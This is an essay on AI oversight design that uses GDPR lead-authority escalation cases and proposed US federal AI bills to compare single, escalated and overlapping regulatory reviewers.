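When two reviewers disagree about the same system, central escalation sends the case to a higher body whose decision binds the reviewers. The EU has used this approach since May 2018 to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. Most GDPR cases concern penalties for what a company has already done, not permission to do something new, so a lenient authority is one that investigates slowly, overlooks violations or proposes a small fine.

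### How a company gets a lead authority

Under the GDPR, a company that handles people's data in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, the national authority of the country where it has its main establishment. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how to use the data and has the power to carry out those decisions. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it.

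A company can therefore influence who supervises it by moving those decisions to another office. In January 2019 France's authority was able to fine Google €50 million because Google's Irish headquarters didn't yet make the relevant decisions about users' data. The next day, under a change Google had announced in December, its Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. The French authority later fined Google over cookies, but under a separate law that has no lead-authority system.

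### The complaint about Ireland

Ireland is also the lead authority for Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X. Critics suspect that it is lenient with them because its economy depends on their jobs and taxes. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. That year the European Parliament called on the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland.

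The Irish regulator replied that it had concluded most of the cross-border complaints it had led. Both claims can be true, because the regulator can conclude a complaint by getting the two sides to settle, without deciding whether the company's practices are legal. Helen Dixon, who led the regulator until 2024, also argued that large cases take time because companies appeal and courts overturn decisions reached by unfair procedures. The regulator pointed out that it had imposed two thirds of Europe's data protection fines by value in 2022, but other authorities had forced it to raise some of the largest.

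It's hard to show that these companies chose Ireland for its data regulator. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, long before the GDPR, and Ireland offered low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce. Pollman noted that a country's other laws and conditions often deter arbitrage. But Ireland's were attractive, so a company could benefit from a lenient regulator without having looked for one.

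### What happens when other authorities object

The lead authority can't close a major cross-border case alone:

1. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection."
3. If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities.
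4. The board decides by a two-thirds majority within a month, or two months in complex cases. If it fails to, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.
5. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the board's.

In December 2020 Ireland's data protection authority proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for not telling people clearly how it used their data. Eight other authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board found further violations and told Ireland to raise the fine and cut WhatsApp's time to comply from six months to three. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021.

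| Case (year of final decision) | Lead authority | Fine first proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | Ireland | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | Ireland | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Accor, marketing emails (2022) | France | €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Facebook, personalized ads (2022) | Ireland | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
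| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | Ireland | None | €1.2 billion |

The authorities often disagreed about more than the size of the fine. In the Facebook case, Ireland accepted Meta's argument that it needed people's data to fulfill its contract with them, but the board rejected it. In the transfers case, Ireland thought an order to stop the transfers was enough, while four other authorities wanted a fine as well. In the Accor case, the board found another authority's draft too mild.

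These cases show that a central body can overrule a lenient reviewer, though a larger fine isn't necessarily a better one. They aren't evidence of how lenient Ireland usually is, because uncontested drafts never reach the board.

Later cases suggest that Ireland's regulator and the other authorities now disagree less. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million, Meta €251 million and TikTok €530 million, and no other authority objected to any of the draft decisions. The regulator may have learned what the others would accept, but it also had new leaders from early 2024, and the violations may have been clearer than in earlier cases.

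### Delays and court challenges

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed its complaint about Facebook's ads on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the final decision came on the last day of 2022. The board had the case for only a small part of that time. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland took two years to produce a draft, while the board settled the dispute in about two months. Unlike the board's review, the lead authority's investigation had no deadline, and the other authorities can't formally object until the lead authority gives them a draft. A slow lead authority can therefore protect a company without making any lenient decisions.

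An authority can use a faster route in urgent cases. It can ban a practice in its own country for up to three months and ask the board to act. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, did this in July 2023 because Meta was still using people's behavior to target ads. In October the board told Ireland to ban the practice throughout the area covered by the GDPR. But in 2021 the board had turned down a similar request from Hamburg's authority about WhatsApp because it saw no urgency.

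Court challenges add years to the process. The Irish regulator sued the board for ordering a broader investigation of Meta's use of sensitive data, and lost in January 2025. WhatsApp sued over the board's decision behind its €225 million fine. A lower court ruled in 2022 that the company couldn't challenge the board directly. The EU's highest court reversed that ruling in February 2026 and sent the case back, more than four years after the fine. By the end of 2025, Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in fines, but companies had paid only a small part of that because they generally don't have to pay while they appeal.

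In November 2025 the EU adopted new procedural rules, which apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so they can object to a narrow investigation before it ends. But an AI developer may replace a model several times in the 27 months a complex case can take.

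### How AI companies fared

Italy's authority could act alone against OpenAI in March 2023 because OpenAI had no EU establishment. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI added privacy protections. In February 2024, OpenAI's Dublin company took over responsibility for European users, which made Ireland the lead authority. That December, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier conduct and referred any violations that might be continuing to Ireland. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

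OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open an office in Dublin, and no public evidence suggests it was looking for leniency. Still, the move meant the authority that had stopped ChatGPT could no longer do so alone, except temporarily in urgent cases.

Meta planned to start training AI in June 2024 on Europeans' public posts, but paused at the request of Ireland's data protection authority after complaints in several countries. The Irish authority then asked the European Data Protection Board for a general opinion on using personal data in AI models. The board answered in December that developers can do this without people's consent in some circumstances, but it didn't rule on Meta's plan. Meta changed the plan and began training in May 2025. Hamburg's authority had considered an urgent ban but dropped it in favor of a common European approach.

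Of these cases, this one comes closest to an approval, because the authorities examined the plan before most of the training took place. Escalation gave them a common view of the law but left the decision about Meta itself to Ireland. It also contributed to a delay of nearly a year.

Ireland acted against X faster than its critics might have expected. X began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, in May 2024. In August, Ireland took the company to court, using an emergency power for the first time, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. But X had already been using the posts for about three months, and a ruling has less effect after training than before it because it is difficult to remove particular data from a trained model. Ireland opened an inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and another in February 2026 into sexualized images of real people that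 Grok had generated.

### Who can escalate a decision

The GDPR lets other authorities challenge a draft decision that they think is too lenient. Many approval systems let only the applicant appeal, usually after a refusal. This protects applicants from mistakes, but it also gives them a second chance at approval.

Suppose that a first reviewer and a central body each approve 10 percent of unsafe systems, and that their errors are independent. If every refused developer appeals, the central body approves a tenth of the 90 percent of unsafe systems that the first reviewer refused, so 10 + 9 = 19 percent of unsafe systems are approved in total.

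The table shows how the result depends on what reaches the central body. As in the earlier examples, 20 percent of the systems are unsafe.

| What the central body decides | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Share of cases it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| All refusals | 19% | 99% | 26% |
| All approvals | 1% | 81% | 74% |
| All refusals and approvals | 10% | 90% | 100% |
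| Disagreements between two first reviewers | 2.8% | 97.2% | 18% |

Approvals must be open to review too, but if the central body ignores the first reviewer's findings and is no more accurate, reviewing every decision only replaces one set of errors with another. The last arrangement does better because it combines the judgments of several reviewers. It is a version of the two-of-three rule that needs fewer reviews, since every system gets two initial reviews and a third only when those two disagree.

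The law must also specify who can challenge an approval. Other reviewers are obvious candidates because they have the expertise and may know about an earlier refusal. People affected by an AI system may notice harm sooner, but they often don't know the system exists until it rejects them. A public advocate inside the central body could bring cases for them. Competitors have the money and motive to object, but some would use objections to delay a rival.

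### What triggers escalation

The most obvious case to escalate is an approval that follows a refusal. In the earlier example with three equally strict reviewers, a developer that tried all of them got an unsafe system approved 27 percent of the time. If a central body that is just as strict reviews every unchanged system approved after a refusal, unsafe approvals fall to about 12 percent, while 99 percent of safe systems still pass. The central body handles only 11 percent of the cases.

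This trigger depends on a reliable register of refusals, and it can't catch a lenient approval on the first application. The central body could also review cases where two reviewers disagree, a random sample of first approvals, and systems that could cause severe harm. For the hiring system, a regulator might escalate an approval if another agency's tests showed a large gap between older and younger applicants. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator could escalate every approval, because a mistaken approval might be impossible to correct after release.

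A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the central body misses it. If the approval then stands, the body can let a dangerous system through by doing nothing. If the approval lapses, a slow body can ruin a small company with a safe product. One solution is to let low-risk approvals stand and make high-risk ones wait for a decision. The first reviewer also needs a deadline, or it can prevent escalation by never deciding.

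Finally, the central body's decision has to bind the reviewers it overrules, unlike the US Judicial Conference's policy on judge shopping. An advisory opinion can help where reviewers misunderstand a rule, but it won't do much about a reviewer that wants to be lenient. A binding decision must also be open to appeal in court, which brings back the risk of delay. A law could let a ban take effect during an appeal and make the developer show why the ban should be lifted.

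### The federal bills in Congress

In the United States, the main proposals as of December 2026 would create a new central reviewer instead of a body that settles disputes between states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress hasn't passed any of them.

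| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |

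A developer couldn't escape any of these regulators by moving to another state. But it might still be able to shop among verification organizations under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, depending on who chooses and pays them. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by having the government do the testing, including before a company uses a model internally. This approach works only if the government has enough skilled staff, and evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views.

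Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the federal testing center, CAISI, require limits on how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. It would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

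An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, shows how an emergency power might work (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A developer that received an emergency order could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington, DC. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

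Those protections are reasonable for a company that might lose its main product overnight. But under the July text, an order from the Secretary was the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary wrongly decided not to act, no other federal agency could step in on that ground. The final bill should say who can challenge a failure to issue an order, or it will repeat the problem of letting only applicants appeal.

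### Federal rules and state powers

The July version would have prevented states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from the most capable models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the preceding draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for such models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

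Sponsors have since moved toward a federal minimum. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. A September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), also asked for a federal minimum that leaves room for state safeguards. Its signatories included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute.

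Keeping state powers may cost votes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July bill. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans, co-led that bill but hasn't formally signed on to the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

A federal minimum also gives less protection than it may seem to if the states have no approval requirements of their own. If a federal regulator wrongly cleared a dangerous model, California, New York and Illinois could punish a developer that broke their rules, but they could not block the model. A state would have to pass a law giving it that power before it could act as a second check.

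### Landau's case for overlapping reviewers

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlap between government agencies, which reformers usually treated as waste, can be useful. He compared agencies to the parts of a machine. An engineer makes a machine reliable by adding spare parts instead of trying to make one perfect part. If each of two independent brakes fails once in 100 uses, both fail only once in 10,000. Landau saw the same principle in American government, where courts, Congress, the president and the states can each make up for another's failure.

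Landau's brake analogy supports having several AI reviewers only if each can stop an unsafe system. If one approval is enough, each additional reviewer gives an unsafe system another chance to be approved. The analogy also requires that reviewers fail independently, and AI reviewers who use the same tests may not.

The predecessor to the FRONTIER Act combined one standard with overlapping enforcement. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), state attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government and could have received developers' confidential filings, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." A state could have sued a developer that the federal government ignored, but the state couldn't have fixed a federal standard that was too weak.

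### One body to weaken or capture

A central body concentrates lobbying, because a company that wants lenient treatment has to influence one regulator, or the legislators who write its rules, instead of fifty states. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This is one journalist's opinion of a draft, but it shows how much can depend on the wording of a single federal law.

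Legislators can also weaken a regulator by giving it too little money. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the July bill gave its new office no budget or hiring authority, yet required regulations within 180 days. Without time to examine systems, a regulator in that position might approve them anyway or delay safe ones.

Federal supervision isn't always stricter than state supervision. Banking groups made this complaint when the OCC approved charters for crypto firms. The head of a federal regulator may also answer to a president who opposes strict rules, such as Donald Trump, who signed the 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

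Centralizing too early can also prevent experiments. If Illinois requires outside audits and California doesn't, researchers can later compare how developers behave, although this is harder because the same developers often operate in both states. A single national rule from the start would prevent that comparison, and the loss is greatest while nobody knows which tests work. But an experiment is useful only if someone records the results, and the people exposed to a weak rule usually haven't agreed to take part.

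### Central bodies between countries

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to ask whether AI needs one international organization. A central body could have more political power, avoid duplicate work and make it cheaper for poorer countries and civil society groups to take part. It could also be hard to change and slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

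They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth. A treaty with strict rules may drive away the countries that matter most, while one that everybody will sign may require very little. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations partly so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. For AI, if a strict central reviewer left out a leading country, developers could seek approval there instead, but a weak reviewer that included every country might approve too much.

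Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping helps or harms. They mostly mean countries and campaigners choosing where to negotiate rules, which differs from a developer choosing who will judge its product. Rich countries, for instance, moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the objections of developing countries. But changing forums can also get around a body that one side has blocked. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines switched forums and secured a treaty banning the mines.

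A developer might need a second reviewer because the first is incompetent or influenced by a competitor. A central body that hears appeals would provide a second review without letting the developer choose the most lenient reviewer.

Cihon and colleagues see a risk of capture in both centralized and fragmented oversight. A single institution may be cheaper to lobby, but when there are many forums, large companies and powerful countries can afford to send representatives to all of them, while smaller groups can't. They warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation," because it might survive for years and block better efforts. They suggest regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule unless legislators renew it.

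The evidence comes from treaties between governments, which have to consent to be bound. Congress can create a federal regulator much faster than 125 countries can agree on a trade deal, but it can also leave a poor law in place for decades.

### Three arrangements compared

A country could use a single reviewer, several reviewers with a central body to settle disagreements, or a federal reviewer with states free to add their own requirements. The next table compares these arrangements using the same approval rates as before. In the second, two ordinary reviewers judge each system and the central body decides only when they disagree. In the third, one state adds its own approval requirement. The last column shows the results if lobbying or understaffing makes the single, central or federal body approve 30 percent of unsafe systems instead of 10 percent, while the other reviewers' rates stay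 the same.

| Arrangement | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved if the top body becomes lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Central body decides disagreements | 97% | 3% | 6% |
| Federal minimum, in the state with its own review | 81% | 1% | 3% |
| Federal minimum, in other states | 90% | 10% | 30% |

A single central reviewer prevents forum shopping with the fewest resources, but its mistakes affect everyone. It suits a small field where expertise is scarce, if someone outside the reviewing body can challenge its approvals.

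Of the options considered here, escalating disputes to a central body is the best at letting safe systems through. A lenient central body also does less damage because it reviews only the disputed cases. But this arrangement needs at least two competent reviewers for each system, and few governments can currently test the most capable models even once. Having the ordinary reviewers take turns going first, with a second reviewer examining only a sample of systems, would require fewer resources but provide less protection.

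When states can set stricter rules than a federal minimum, a state that does its own review protects its residents, but they also lose access to more systems that are safe. People in other states depend on the federal reviewer. Under this arrangement, unlike with a single reviewer, a state can respond when the federal reviewer fails, without waiting for Congress. This helps less when a model causes harm across state lines, because a cyberattack launched with a model allowed in a lenient state can still reach a hospital in a strict one.
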